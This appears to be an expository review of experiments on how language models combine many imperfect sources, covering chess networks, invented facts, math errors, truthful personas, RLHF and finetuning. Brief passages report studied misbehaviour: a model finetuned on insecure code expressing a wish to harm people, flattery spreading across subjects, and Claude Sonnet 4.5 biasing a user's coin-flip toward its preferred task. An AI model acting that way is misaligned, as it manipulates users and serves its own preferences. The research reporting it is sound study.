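Lichess, a free chess website, rates its players using Glicko-2, which raises ratings after wins and lowers them after losses, with larger changes for surprising results. Zhang and colleagues made three training sets from about a billion games that people played on the site in 2023, excluding players rated above 1000, 1300 and 1500, respectively. They trained a 50-million-parameter network on each set.

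The training data recorded each game as a string of characters giving the moves and the result. It did not include the board, the rules or the players' ratings, and the networks learned only to predict the next character. So when a network plays, its move is a prediction of what somebody in the training set would do.

Each network then played 300 games against three levels of Stockfish, a strong chess program, and lost any game in which it failed to write a legal move in five attempts. At a temperature of 0.001, the networks with caps of 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. As the theory predicts, they surpassed their sources only at low temperatures. Elsewhere, Zhang and colleagues rate the network with the 1000 cap at about 1450, which is 450 points above its cap. Under the Elo formula, on which Glicko-2 builds, a player with that lead has an expected score of about 93%, so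 this network should usually beat even the best player it learned from.

To find out where the improvement came from, the researchers analysed 100 games that this network played at a temperature of 0.001. At every position they also sampled 100 moves from it at temperature 1 and used Stockfish to grade the results.

| Temperature | Best move | One of the three best | One of the five best | Average chance of winning |
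|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.6% | 44.0% | 56.3% | 37.8% |
| 0.75 | 25.1% | 47.8% | 60.4% | 38.8% |
| 0.001 | 29.6% | 54.3% | 66.9% | 40.0% |

Choosing the best move seven percentage points more often can lift a network far above its sources because the gain is very uneven. In most positions, lowering the temperature made little difference, but in some it raised the estimated chance of winning by more than five percentage points. Zhang and colleagues explain that a weak player may play reasonably for most of a game and then blunder at the decisive moment. In one of their examples, White has pinned a black rook against the queen, and every reply except one loses a lot of material. If players who miss that reply make different mistakes, lowering the temperature shifts probability from those mistakes to the right move.

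Even at the lowest temperature, the network chose a different move from Stockfish's best about 70% of the time. Many of those moves were probably almost as good. Others may have been mistakes that weak players tend to share, which a vote among those players would not remove. The network should still lose more often than it wins against the easiest of the three Stockfish levels.

The network with the 1500 cap did not surpass its sources, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that those sources were not varied enough. They suggest that a player rated 1000 plays roughly like one rated 1500 who makes extra, scattered errors, but that the same is not true of players rated 1500 and 2000. To check this, they measured how much the players' moves varied in positions that came up often. The measure is 0 if everybody plays the same move and 1 if every legal move is equally common. White has 20 possible first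 moves, so if half of all players pushed the king's pawn and half the queen's pawn, the measure would be 1/log₂ 20, or about 0.23. The average was lower in the training sets with higher caps, which fits their explanation.

This evidence is only suggestive. The measure covers only positions with more than 100 recorded moves, which excludes most positions between about move 16 and the endgame because nearly all of them are unique. It also counts all variety, including cases where players choose different but equally good moves. Three training sets are too few to establish a trend. A simpler possibility is that a small network that plays without being shown the board may be unable to play much better than a rating of 1500, whoever it learns from. That would also explain why the networks with caps of 1000 and 1300 ended up at the same level.

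In the middle of a game, the training set usually contains no moves from the same position, so the network usually can't be literally counting votes. It has to generalize from what people did in similar positions. Evans's version of the voting account includes a measure of similarity for the same reason, and in chess the network has to learn that measure itself.

It is also unclear how much the network gained from having many sources. Low temperature can remove a single player's occasional blunders, as Proposition 3 showed, and later experiments with models of individual players bear on this possibility. Zhang and colleagues isolated the effect of different sources in a much simpler simulation. Five experts sorted points into ten classes, each always using its own slightly wrong version of the correct rule. The program that learned from all five beat the best of them at low temperatures when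 their rules differed enough. Since no expert ever varied its answer for a given point, the benefit must have come from combining them.

### Invented facts from simulated experts

Abreu and colleagues ran a similar test with ordinary sentences. They took the structure of part of Wikidata, a public database of facts, and had GPT-4o-mini replace the names with made-up ones. This produced a fictional world of about 25,000 entities and 54,500 facts, such as "The place of death of Glimmerhold is Galadron Abyss." They then continued training GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, on text about this world. None of these facts could have been in GPT-2's original training data.

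Each simulated expert has its own set of beliefs about the world. In the first experiment, every belief has the same probability of being correct, and each false one replaces a name with another of the same kind, such as one country with another. The expert then writes paragraphs, each stating in random order what it believes about one entity. Unlike a chess player, who may later find a move they once missed, each expert makes the same mistakes every time. GPT-2 can therefore outperform the experts only because their mistakes differ from one another.

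The experts each wrote an equal share of ten million paragraphs. GPT-2 then completed sentences such as "The place of death of Glimmerhold is", and only the exact name counted as correct. With 100 experts who each got 20% of the facts right, GPT-2 completed more than 80% of the sentences correctly when it always chose the most likely continuation. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of the experts.

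The number of experts matters because it determines how thinly the errors spread. With 100 experts, about 20 know any given fact. If the other 80 choose among 50 plausible wrong names, each wrong name gets fewer than two votes on average. With five experts, there is often a tie or no correct vote. Even if no two gave the same wrong name, a plurality vote among five, with ties broken at random, would be right only about 34% of the time.

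This is the clearest evidence so far that training on next-word prediction can lead a model to combine experts' answers in something like a vote, and that the result can be far more accurate than any single expert. But it does not favour Evans's account over Andreas's, because the test prompt is a single unfinished sentence with no clue to which expert is writing.

In the second experiment, the experts were specialists. Abreu and colleagues divided the facts into 5,000 clusters and made each expert more reliable in some than in others. Overall, an expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. A setting called α determined how far the experts kept to subjects they knew. An expert who is right about a share *s* of the facts in a cluster mentions each of them with probability

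$$\alpha s + (1-\alpha)$$

When α is 1, an expert who is right about 90% of one cluster and 1% of the others is 90 times as likely to mention a given fact from the familiar cluster as one from another cluster. When α is 0.8, the expert is right about 92% of the familiar cluster and about 21% of the others, so the ratio falls to 4.4. GPT-2 became more accurate as α rose from 0.8 to 1, and with enough experts it reached nearly perfect accuracy at both levels of knowledge. A network can therefore learn almost everything its sources know, even when each source knows only one fact in a hundred.

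Abreu and colleagues conclude that selection can overcome misconceptions that non-experts share. Their experiment supports this less directly than the previous one supports voting, because they do not say that its non-experts shared particular false answers. If each non-expert's errors were independent, voting would explain part of the result.

Suppose that one specialist and 99 non-specialists have the reliabilities just given. With α at 0.8, the non-specialists together mention a fact about 22 times as often as the specialist does. The specialist's answer can still be the most common if the non-specialists' errors are scattered, but not if they all believe the same falsehood. Even with α at 1, the non-specialists together mention the fact slightly more often than the specialist, so a falsehood they all shared would still be the most common answer.

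### Combining two facts that no expert knew together

For questions that no single expert could answer, Abreu and colleagues switched to the one-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.2. Each expert now knew a single cluster of facts and made no mistakes. For example, one might know who wrote a film, and another might know which award that writer had won. The model had to name the award the film's writer had won without having seen the two facts together.

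To teach the model the form of such questions, the researchers added up to 80,000 two-step examples in which one expert knew both facts. With all 80,000, the model answered 34% of the new questions correctly, compared with about 20% for simple shortcuts such as naming the most common entity of the right kind. The model answered almost all direct questions about individual facts correctly, so its failures came from combining facts. Stating the individual facts in more varied language raised the score to 37%, but rephrasing the two-step examples made no difference.

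The simplicity argument of Abreu and colleagues had suggested that the model might do better. They calculated that an idealised learner, which always chooses the simplest adequate solution, starts to chain facts once the number of two-step examples it has seen exceeds the number of single facts plus an allowance for the added complexity of chaining. With 80,000 examples and about 54,500 facts, this learner should have answered all the new questions, unless that allowance was very large. The model answered a third of them, so its preference for simple solutions was much weaker than the idealisation assumes.

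Writing down the intermediate step helped far more than extra phrasing. When the model named the film's writer before naming the award, it got over 60% right. A language model can therefore do Cunningham's interpolation, but in this test it was unreliable when it didn't write down the intermediate step.

### A right and a wrong answer to every problem

In the experiments with chess and invented facts, many of the errors were scattered. Krestnikov compared scattered errors directly with systematic ones. His study is a single-author preprint, and he has withdrawn some of the claims in its first version, so its results deserve less confidence than a replicated finding would.

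Krestnikov made two versions of a training text in which each of 5,000 problems appears twice, once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. The problems involve multi-step arithmetic, factoring, equations and differentiation. In one version, the wrong solutions contain random slips. For example, 6*x* + 15 − 4*x* might become 2*x* + 11 instead of 2*x* + 15. In the other, they consistently follow a false rule for each type of problem, such as *a*(*b* + *c*) = *ab* + *c*. He trained networks of four sizes on these texts from scratch.

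His main measure is the correct answer's share of the probability that the network gives to the competing answers:

$$\text{share}=\frac{p(\text{correct})}{p(\text{correct})+\sum_{w}p(w)}$$

The sum covers every wrong answer *w* that his error generator could have produced for that problem. Half of the solutions in the text are correct, so a perfect imitator would score 50% against either kind of error. A higher score would mean that training favours correct answers beyond their frequency in the text.

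The correct answer received 59.0% of the probability against random slips in the largest network, which has 86 million parameters. It had no advantage over the consistent false rules, with a share between 46.7% and 49.3% on problems where the correct and false solutions were equally long. The largest network gave almost the same results with a second text, in which each problem appeared only once, with either a right or a wrong solution. There, the correct answer received 59.4% against random slips and 50.1% against consistent rules.

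Krestnikov had expected this difference because predicting text well is mathematically equivalent to compressing it. The correct rules are compact because a few of them generate thousands of answers, whereas each random error must be stored separately. A consistent false rule is as compact as the true one, so a bias toward compact explanations would not make a network more likely to learn the true rule. He now offers compression as an interpretation and says that his experiments do not measure it.

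On a larger set of problems, the correct answer's share against random slips also fell from 59% to 45.5% for a network of the same size. On that set, the share clearly exceeded 50% only in networks of a newer design with 418 and 474 million parameters, where it was 57% and 55%. A network of the older design with 413 million parameters reached 51%, which Krestnikov regards as inconclusive.

### Why the usual score is too high

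Researchers often test such preferences by counting how often the correct answer gets a higher probability than one wrong answer. The effect of random slips looks much larger by this pairwise score.

| Parameters | Correct answer's share of probability | Pairwise score |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 71.7% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 84.1% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 89.2% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 87.4% |

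The network with 26 million parameters gives the correct answer a higher probability than the wrong one in 89% of the comparisons, yet it gives most of the total probability to wrong answers. This is possible because each problem has several wrong answers. Suppose a network copies the frequencies in the text, with 50% for the correct answer and 10% for each of five slips. The correct answer is five times as likely as any one slip, so the pairwise score is 100%, even though the network doesn't favor correct answers beyond their frequency in the text. With a single false rule, each problem has only one wrong answer, and the pairwise score of such a network would be no better than chance.

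Low shares can also be misleading. Krestnikov trained some networks on error-free text, where the correct answer should get all the probability. In one such test, the largest network gave it 99.7%, but the smallest gave it only 64% because it had not learned the mathematics well enough. A share below 50% in a small network may therefore be due to poor mathematical ability rather than a preference for false answers.

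This problem with the pairwise score led Krestnikov to withdraw the result he had presented as his most revealing. He had trained the smallest networks on text with several false rules for each type of problem, assigning one of them at random to each problem. With two false rules instead of one, the pairwise score rose from 47% to 78%. He took this as strong support for the compression theory. With two rules, he argued, a network has to store an extra bit of information per problem to record which rule applied, so the false answers become harder to learn.

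| False rules | Each wrong answer's share of the text | Pairwise score | Correct answer's share of probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 46.6% | 47.9% |
| 2 | 25% | 77.6% | 47.8% |
| 3 | 17% | 82.8% | 41.8% |
| 5 | 10% | 84.8% | 41.9% |
| 10 | 5% | 88.3% | 38.7% |

The last column does not support the argument. Adding a second false rule did not change the correct answer's share and split the rest between two wrong answers. Krestnikov therefore no longer claims that false answers lose more probability the harder they are to compress. He also reports an exception to the basic contrast. In a separate series of tests, the correct answer's share against a single false rule was 55.6% in the largest network and higher in the smaller ones.

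The withdrawn result is still relevant to what users see. Near temperature 0, the model picks an answer with 48% of the probability over two alternatives with 26% each. So a second false rule can make the output more accurate even though training has not made the true answer more probable. In the experiment with 100 experts, this low-temperature effect was far larger than the nine-point gain from training in Krestnikov's best case.

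In his other tests, random slips and a consistent false rule had different effects when they outnumbered correct solutions. When each problem came with four different random slips and one correct solution, the correct answer made up 20% of the text, but the largest network gave it a probability of 36%. There were about eight possible slips per problem, so each got around 8%. When solutions following a consistent false rule outnumbered correct ones by four to one, a small network gave the false answer the higher probability in 90% of comparisons. Even when the split was only 60% to 40%, the false answer got the higher probability in 72% of comparisons. These comparisons involve only one wrong answer per problem, so the results cannot have been distorted by probability being divided among several wrong answers.

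Krestnikov also had the largest networks write out solutions at the lowest temperature. Those trained on text with random slips solved 70% of the factoring problems, compared with 38% for those trained on text with consistent false rules. The figures were 80% and 57% for differentiation, and 61% and 46% for equations. The networks trained on random slips solved none of the multi-step arithmetic problems, so a network can assign a higher probability to a correct answer than to a wrong one and still fail to produce it.

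### Varied errors with a common cause

Errors can look scattered and still follow a pattern. People who mistake miles for kilometres give a different wrong number for every distance, but a reader who notices the confusion can predict every error. Krestnikov tested a case of this kind, which he calls a learnable selector. Each wrong answer was the true product plus one of ten fixed amounts, determined by a digit calculated from the problem. A network could therefore learn to predict the error for a problem it had never seen.

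The networks partly learned the pattern, and the correct answer's share fell below 50%. The contrast was clear in networks of the newer design with more than 400 million parameters, where the share had been above 50% with random slips. When the choice depended on two or three digits, the networks learned the pattern less well, and the share returned to about 50%. Whether a network can predict the errors may therefore matter more than how many different errors there are.

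Krestnikov cautions that the two texts contained different problems, so the lower share may mean that the networks were less sure of the correct answer, not that they favoured the wrong one. The correct answer was still about twice as likely as the specific error that fit the pattern, so a network at the lowest temperature would usually output the correct answer.

He also tried the comparison on Wikipedia paragraphs, with less success. He replaced names at random in some and consistently in others, so that France, for example, always became Japan. The correct version won slightly under half of the comparisons against consistent swaps, much as in mathematics, and about 70% against random swaps. But with thousands of possible replacements, the 70% score does not measure preference. The share of probability was no better as a measure, because even networks trained on unaltered text gave the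 correct name at most 6% when all the possible replacements were counted. The evidence that training itself favours the truth over scattered errors therefore comes only from mathematics.

### From small networks to deployed models

Because the experimenters chose the errors, these studies can establish causes in a way that tests of commercial chatbots cannot. They show that training a model only to predict text can make it more accurate than any of its sources, depending on how the sources' errors are distributed. The model needs no human ratings, written reasoning or signal of which sources are right. Both findings hold for small models, and Zhang and colleagues found that lower temperatures also improved the answers of language models with up to seven billion parameters on a test of reading comprehension. However, that test could not show whether a model surpassed its sources, because the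 prompt supplied the passage containing the answer.

These experiments don't show how often deployed models arrive at their answers in this way. Real writers read each other, argue, cite evidence and correct mistakes, which the simulated experts never do, and real writers' errors are partly shared and partly their own. Web text also contains many clues about who is writing, from spelling to the name of the publication, but the test questions about invented facts and mathematics had none. A larger model may use those clues to discount unreliable sources, or detect that a claim conflicts with other things it has learned. Abreu and colleagues call their set-up limited and ask for tests in more realistic settings.

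*Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) comes closer to real conditions by examining mistakes in published documents, such as EU laws, that the publishers later corrected. Such a mistake resembles a consistent false rule more than a random slip, because everyone who copies the original text reproduces it exactly. When five language models gave a definite answer, it matched the erroneous version 45% of the time, which is close to chance. This resembles Krestnikov's result for systematic errors, but the test cannot show whether the models had learned both versions or neither. In a follow-up with both passages in the prompt, the models chose the corrected one 93% of the time when labels identified it as the correction. Without labels, the four larger models mostly chose whichever passage came second.

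Deployed chatbots also go through further training that none of the three experiments included. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) notes that base models may reproduce factual errors from their training text, and later training reduces some of these, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. A chatbot that rejects a popular misconception may therefore have learned to do so after pretraining, even if the misconception was more common than the truth in its pretraining text.

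## How finetuning changes which sources count

Finetuning examples cover a tiny share of the questions that users ask. If a chatbot rejects misconceptions that appear in none of those examples, finetuning must have changed something more general than individual answers. It may have given more weight to a whole class of sources.

In a hypothetical case, 30% of the text about popular misconceptions comes from careful sources, which give the true answer 90% of the time. The other 70% comes from careless sources, which give it 20% of the time. A model that imitates this text perfectly gives the true answer 41% of the time. Developers then finetune the model on true answers to three questions about misconceptions. A careful source is 4.5 times as likely as a careless one to give each of these answers. If the model treats all three answers as coming from one kind of writer, then by Bayes' rule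 the probability that this writer is careful rises from 30% to 66% after one example and to about 98% after three. The model now gives the true answer 88% of the time on a fourth misconception, even in a field the examples didn't cover. Finetuning on three false answers instead would have lowered the rate from 41% to 20%.

Finetuning here only changes which sources the model draws on, because the true answers were already in its training text. The example assumes that sources who are careful about one topic are careful about the others. If the true answers about diet came from doctors who were usually wrong about history, finetuning on diet would make the model's answers about history worse.

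### Finetuning on true and false answers

Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* that real models work roughly like this. They suggest that truthful sources, such as the BBC and the New York Times, share features including a formal style and many beliefs. A model can group such sources into a "truthful persona", infer from the text so far whether that persona is writing, and answer accordingly.

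They tested the idea on Alpaca, which Stanford researchers made by finetuning Meta's LLaMA to follow instructions. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a set that many people answer with popular falsehoods. They used 80% of the set for finetuning and kept the other 164 questions for testing. They trained one copy of Alpaca to give true answers and another to give false ones. The finetuning questions contained no facts that would help with the test. For example, knowing that blood type has no influence on personality doesn't show that a single day's weather is weak evidence about the climate.

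| Finetuning data | TruthfulQA, graded by a model | TruthfulQA, graded by the researchers | Second set of misconceptions, graded by the researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0% ± 7.4 | 31.7% ± 7.1 | 54.2% ± 10.7 |
| True answers | 74.4% ± 6.6 | 58.0% ± 7.5 | 59.4% ± 10.5 |
| False answers | 9.8% ± 4.5 | 6.7% ± 3.8 | 30.7% ± 9.9 |
| TriviaQA | 24.4% ± 6.5 | 15.2% ± 5.4 | 45.3% ± 10.7 |
| MS MARCO | 37.8% ± 7.4 | 21.3% ± 6.2 | 49.2% ± 10.7 |

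According to the automatic grader, finetuning on true answers raised the share of truthful replies from 39% to 74%, and finetuning on false ones lowered it to 10%. The researchers graded more strictly but found the same pattern.

The last two rows, TriviaQA and MS MARCO, are controls. Both datasets contain ordinary questions with correct answers, and Joshi and colleagues used them to check whether practice at answering any kind of question would have helped, but it didn't. This fits the invented example, because careful and careless sources would both get most ordinary questions right, so a model can learn little from the answers about who is writing. But the example doesn't explain why TriviaQA made Alpaca clearly less truthful. Perhaps its short answers taught the model to reply with a name or a phrase even when a truthful reply would have had to correct the question.

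Joshi and colleagues also removed whole categories from the finetuning data, such as all the stereotypes, superstitions and conspiracy theories. The resulting model did nearly as well on the missing category as one that had seen every category. Finetuning on a fifth of the data matched the full effect, and putting twenty examples in the prompt, without any finetuning, also helped substantially. Such small amounts of data suggest that the model was using something it had already learned.

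### A habit of answering "no"

Many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption, and Joshi and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that "no" is often the correct answer. A model could therefore improve its score by learning to contradict questions, without drawing on better sources. The missing categories can't rule this out because their questions also contain false assumptions, and the trivia controls can't rule it out because trivia questions rarely need contradicting.

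The second set of misconceptions is a better test. Its 83 questions come from BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models, and the researchers removed those that resembled TruthfulQA questions. Finetuning on true answers raised the score by only five percentage points, or about four questions, and the two intervals overlap across about three-quarters of their range. The higher starting score doesn't explain the small gain, because finetuning removed 39% of the untruthful answers on TruthfulQA but only 11% on the second set, by the researchers' grading. Both versions of Alpaca answered the same questions, so comparing them question by question would be a more sensitive test than comparing the intervals.

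Finetuning on false answers transferred more clearly, lowering the score on the second set from 54% to 31%. It must have changed something general in the model, although the change could have been as simple as a habit of agreeing with the question.

Modern chatbots still pick up such habits. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay by Anthropic researchers, describes a case in which somebody asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8. The model confirmed the sum in its chain of thought, but its answer began with "No" and called the sum incorrect, then reversed itself a line later. Marks and colleagues attribute this to a strong bias towards answering "no" to simple arithmetic questions.

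Joshi and colleagues also have evidence that does not involve finetuning on TruthfulQA. They trained a simple classifier to predict whether Alpaca would answer a question truthfully, using only the model's internal state after it had processed the question. The classifier reached an F1 score of about 65%. (F1 combines how many of a classifier's predictions are right with how many of the relevant cases it finds.) The classifier's predictions improved as the model processed more of the question, and were no better than chance when it had processed only the standard instruction.

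They take this as a sign that Alpaca infers a persona while reading. But the classifier was right at most about 70% of the time, and always predicting a false answer would have been right nearly as often, since Alpaca answered roughly 61% of the questions untruthfully. The result also fits the voting account. A model that only tallied remembered answers would be wrong more often on questions about misconceptions that nearly everybody repeats than on questions about misconceptions that many writers have debunked, and a classifier could learn to recognize the two kinds of question.

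### When truthful sources have nothing in common

Nobody can remove the similarities between truthful sources from the real web, so Joshi and colleagues created artificial training text. They invented arithmetic operations and gave each a true meaning and a false one. If an operation's true meaning is addition and its false meaning is subtraction, a truthful source says that combining 3 and 2 gives 5, and an untruthful source says 1. The researchers trained small networks from scratch on such equations, each beginning with a symbol for its source.

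In one version of the text, some sources were right about each operation at least 80% of the time, and others were wrong about each at least 80% of the time. In the other version, each source was reliable about some operations and unreliable about others, with little overlap between sources. This version still included the true meaning of every operation, but no group of sources was truthful in general.

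Four other sources appeared in the text with only three of the four operations, and the researchers tested how the network predicted each source's answers on the fourth. When the text contained a truthful group, the network predicted true answers for the source that had been truthful on the other three operations and false answers for the one that had been untruthful. Without such a group, the predictions followed no clear pattern, and the network even predicted false answers for the most truthful of the four. Joshi and colleagues attribute those false answers to the most similar source in the training text, which was wrong about the fourth operation.

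The network therefore seems to extend a source's behaviour by comparing it with similar sources, whether or not those sources are right. In real finetuning, this means that examples that raise the weight of encyclopedia-like text also lower the weight of everything else, including correct answers that appear mostly in badly spelled forum posts.

Joshi and colleagues also used simple classifiers to read both possible answers from the network's internal state just before it answered. For the most truthful of the four sources, the classifiers recovered the true answer every time and the false one 79% of the time. For the least truthful, they recovered the true answer 93% of the time and the false one 96%. They recovered the result of an unrelated operation only 24% to 48% of the time. The researchers conclude that the network computes both answers and then selects one to suit the source. If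 large models do the same, finetuning only has to change the selection, which would explain why so few examples are enough.

In this simplified version of the web, every equation names its source, whereas a real model has to infer the source from the text. The true and false answers are also equally easy to compute. Krestnikov's results suggest that this affects which answers a model learns to favour, since the networks in his study favoured correct answers over random errors but not over equally simple false rules.

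### Learning which sources to believe

Finetuning can change not only how a model uses text it has already learned, but also how much it learns from text it is later trained on. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, using a 2.8-billion-parameter version of Pythia, a family of open models.

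Researchers replaced the names of famous people with meaningless aliases and finetuned a language model in two stages. The first-stage text contained definitions and, as separate documents, questions with answers. A definition might state that "xyz" is Cleopatra, and a question might ask what xyz did, with the answer "Queen". Each definition began with one of two random strings of letters, which stood for two sources. Definitions from the reliable source always agreed with the answers, while those from the unreliable source never did. For example, an unreliable definition might state that "abc" is Socrates when the answers placed abc in the United Kingdom.

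The second stage contained only definitions, all correct, for new aliases and new people. A third of them carried the reliable source's tag, a third the unreliable source's tag, and a third a tag the model had never seen. Nothing in this text showed which definitions to believe, so any difference in what the model learned had to come from the first stage. The model then answered questions about the new aliases more accurately when the reliable source had defined them than when the unreliable source had.

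The difference was small but statistically significant over 20 repetitions. It was larger when the researchers asked for the name behind an alias. They also varied how well the tags predicted reliability. The model ignored tags that were right only half the time. When the tags were right 95% of the time, a source's reputation outweighed the evidence about an individual definition, and the model learned more from the reliable source's occasional wrong definitions than from the unreliable source's occasional right ones.

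In Pythia models, the effect became noticeable at one billion parameters and grew with model size. This may be because the task requires factual knowledge, such as that Socrates did not live in the United Kingdom. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also found a weak version of the effect in a far smaller network that they trained from scratch on number puzzles, so the effect doesn't strictly require a large model.

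However, when the researchers asked for the name behind an alias, the model did better on definitions with the new tag than on those with the reliable source's tag, even though the reliable source had always been right and the new tag was unfamiliar. Krasheninnikov and colleagues say they are unsure how to explain this. When they combined the two stages into one, the model again did better on the reliable source's definitions. The model may have learned mainly to take less from the unreliable source, and this effect may have partly carried over to the other familiar tag, but nobody has tested this.

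The effect also works differently than in Evans's account. In his formula, truthful documents get extra weight when the model recalls them. In their standard set-up, Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not tell from the model's internal state, while it was answering a question, which tag had introduced the alias, so the model is unlikely to look up a source's reliability before answering. They found some evidence that the difference arises during learning. After the first stage, learning a definition from the reliable source also tended to adjust the model's answers to questions about that person.

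In this experiment, a reliable source is one that agrees with the rest of the text. If pretraining works the same way, a model should learn more from Wikipedia than from an anonymous message board, because Wikipedia helps it predict more of the other text it reads. But Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that a network of conspiracy websites that support one another could have the same advantage. Their evidence comes only from artificial data, so it is not yet clear how much this affects real models.

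### Whose judgements RLHF combines

In RLHF, the sources that matter most may be the raters, who compare pairs of answers. The model that learns to predict their choices, called the reward model, gives each answer *a* a score $u(a)$, and training adjusts the scores so that the following formula matches the raters' choices as closely as possible:

$$P(a\text{ preferred to }b)=\frac{e^{u(a)}}{e^{u(a)}+e^{u(b)}}$$

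The formula has no place for the identity of the rater. If raters disagree, the reward model still has to produce a single ranking. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that this ranking is the same as that of a voting rule called the Borda count. An answer's Borda count is how often raters prefer it, on average, to the other answers:

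$$BC(a)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{b}p(a,b)$$

Here *n* is the number of possible answers, and $p(a,b)$ is the share of comparisons in which raters choose *a* over *b*. The proof assumes unlimited data, a reward model that can assign any scores, and comparisons between randomly chosen pairs.

An invented example shows how this differs from a majority vote. Three people rate four replies to a question about a popular misconception. Two care mainly about accuracy, and the third mainly dislikes bluntness.

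| Reply | Raters 1 and 2 | Rater 3 | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and blunt | 1st | 4th | 6 of 9 |
| Correct but hedged | 2nd | 1st | 7 of 9 |
| Vague | 3rd | 2nd | 4 of 9 |
| Friendly but false | 4th | 3rd | 1 of 9 |

The hedged reply wins, although two of the three raters prefer the blunt one. If the raters had seen only the two correct replies, the blunt one would have won by two to one. The winner therefore depends partly on which bad answers are included. It also depends on whether the raters are honest. If the first rater had falsely ranked the hedged reply last, the blunt reply would have come first, with six comparisons won to the hedged reply's five. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters in general have this incentive to misreport.

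The Borda count also doesn't measure how much a rater cares. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot helps American school students apply to college, and most of the students who rate it come from wealthy families. These students slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, which helps poorer students pay for college. The chatbot learns to mention it less, even though the information matters far more to the minority who need it.

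With only two possible answers, the Borda count is a majority vote. If raters have to choose between a truth and a popular falsehood, the reward model will score higher whichever one most of them believe. Condorcet's theorem then applies to the raters, who are far fewer than the writers of the pretraining text and may have similar backgrounds. Their one advantage over those writers is that they can look up an answer before rating it.

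A reward model trained on conflicting human ratings can learn a compromise that no group of raters asked for. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on a dataset of real ratings in which some raters had chosen the more helpful of two replies and others the less harmful one. They then tested the models on prompts designed to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers. The model trained only on helpfulness ratings gave the harmful reply the higher score 52% of the time, compared with 4% for the model trained only on harmlessness ratings and 25% for the model trained on both.

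Raters choose between replies the model has already produced, so they supply very little of the content. Their ratings change which replies the model is likely to give, so a few ratings can change how much influence millions of web pages have on its replies.

### Finetuning as the choice of a character

Marks and colleagues' account of finetuning resembles the invented example with careful and careless sources. They say pretraining teaches a model to simulate many kinds of people and fictional characters, and later training refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. They treat each finetuning example as evidence about the Assistant's character. They don't claim these ideas are original, and they credit Andreas, Janus and Shanahan, among others.

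Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which finetuning a model to use archaic names for birds led it to state that the United States has 38 states, which was true only between 1876 and 1889. They explain that the training makes the model more confident that it is writing as somebody from the nineteenth century. A tally of answers across the whole web would never produce 38, so the examples must have given more weight to old books, or to an imagined person who had read them, even on a subject unrelated to birds.

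In a well-known experiment, researchers finetuned a model to write insecure computer code, and it began to express a desire to harm people. When the finetuning prompts explicitly asked for insecure code, this effect disappeared. The code was just as insecure, but someone who writes it on request is merely following instructions. This is good evidence that the model infers something about the writer, because if training simply strengthened whatever text the model produces, the result would have been the same in both cases.

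How far such effects spread seems to be fairly regular. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, finetuned five models on unsafe or flattering answers about a single subject and measured how often the same behaviour appeared in others. They found that the two rates approximately follow

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{other}})=\alpha+\beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{trained}})$$

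where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. With invented values of −1 for α and 0.5 for β, raising the rate of unsafe medical advice from 50% to 84% would raise the rate of unsafe advice about home repairs from 16% to 31%. For a given pair of subjects, models from different families mostly fell near the same line, with some exceptions.

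The slope β depended on which layers Mukherjee and colleagues trained. For medical and do-it-yourself advice, it was 0.63 when they updated only the first three layers and 0.37 when they updated only the last three. A model can therefore learn the same examples partly as a change of character and partly as a habit that applies to one subject. Flattery, however, spread almost fully to other subjects whichever layers they trained. They did not test truthfulness, although they list the Alpaca result as an example of the same phenomenon.

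Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their own account is, and think it goes somewhat too far to say that finetuning only updates a model's guesses about the writer. They cite a study in which small models seemed to learn chess puzzles from scratch during finetuning, and they expect longer training to leave more room for abilities that don't come from any simulated character. One of their own experiments also suggests that finetuning changes more than what the model writes as the Assistant. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was flipping a coin to decide between a task the model tends to choose and one it tends to avoid. The model continued the user's message with the result that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. Across many variants of this test, the base model usually gave the two results about equal probability.

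### One character with many sources

If finetuning selects one consistent character, it might seem to follow that a chatbot imitates one person after all. But a consistent character can have many sources of information, just as a librarian can answer questions from thousands of books without changing their tone of voice. The mixture formula can be extended to show this. Let $w(z\mid x)$ be the weight of persona *z* for a question *x*, and $g(i\mid x,z)$ the weight that this persona gives to source *i*:

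$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_z w(z\mid x)\sum_i g(i\mid x,z)\,f_i(y\mid x)$$

If finetuning gives all the weight to one persona, the outer sum over personas disappears, but the inner sum within that persona remains. The Assistant can still answer legal questions as lawyers do and medical questions as doctors do. *R²A* (2026), a paper on making models play assigned roles, similarly divides a model's behaviour into choosing a persona and acting it out, but adds that these need not correspond to separate parts of the network.

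Measurements inside three open models give some support for this separation. For *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) told each model to play 275 characters, from editors to ghosts, and recorded its internal activity while it answered the same 240 questions as each of them. The characters differed mainly in how much they resembled the model's usual assistant. Evaluators and consultants were at the assistant end of this scale, and bards and ghosts were mostly at the other. In ordinary chatbot conversations, differences of persona accounted for 19% to 34% of the variation in the models' activity. Lu and colleagues think much of the rest has to do with the content and grammar of the replies.

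The Assistant does not seem to come from one kind of writer. Lu and colleagues describe it as an amalgamation of many character types. Across the three models, the roles closest to it included the "generalist", the "interpreter" and the "synthesizer". Nearly the same scale appeared in the one base model they mapped this way, so the Assistant probably builds on types of people the model had already learned about from its training text.

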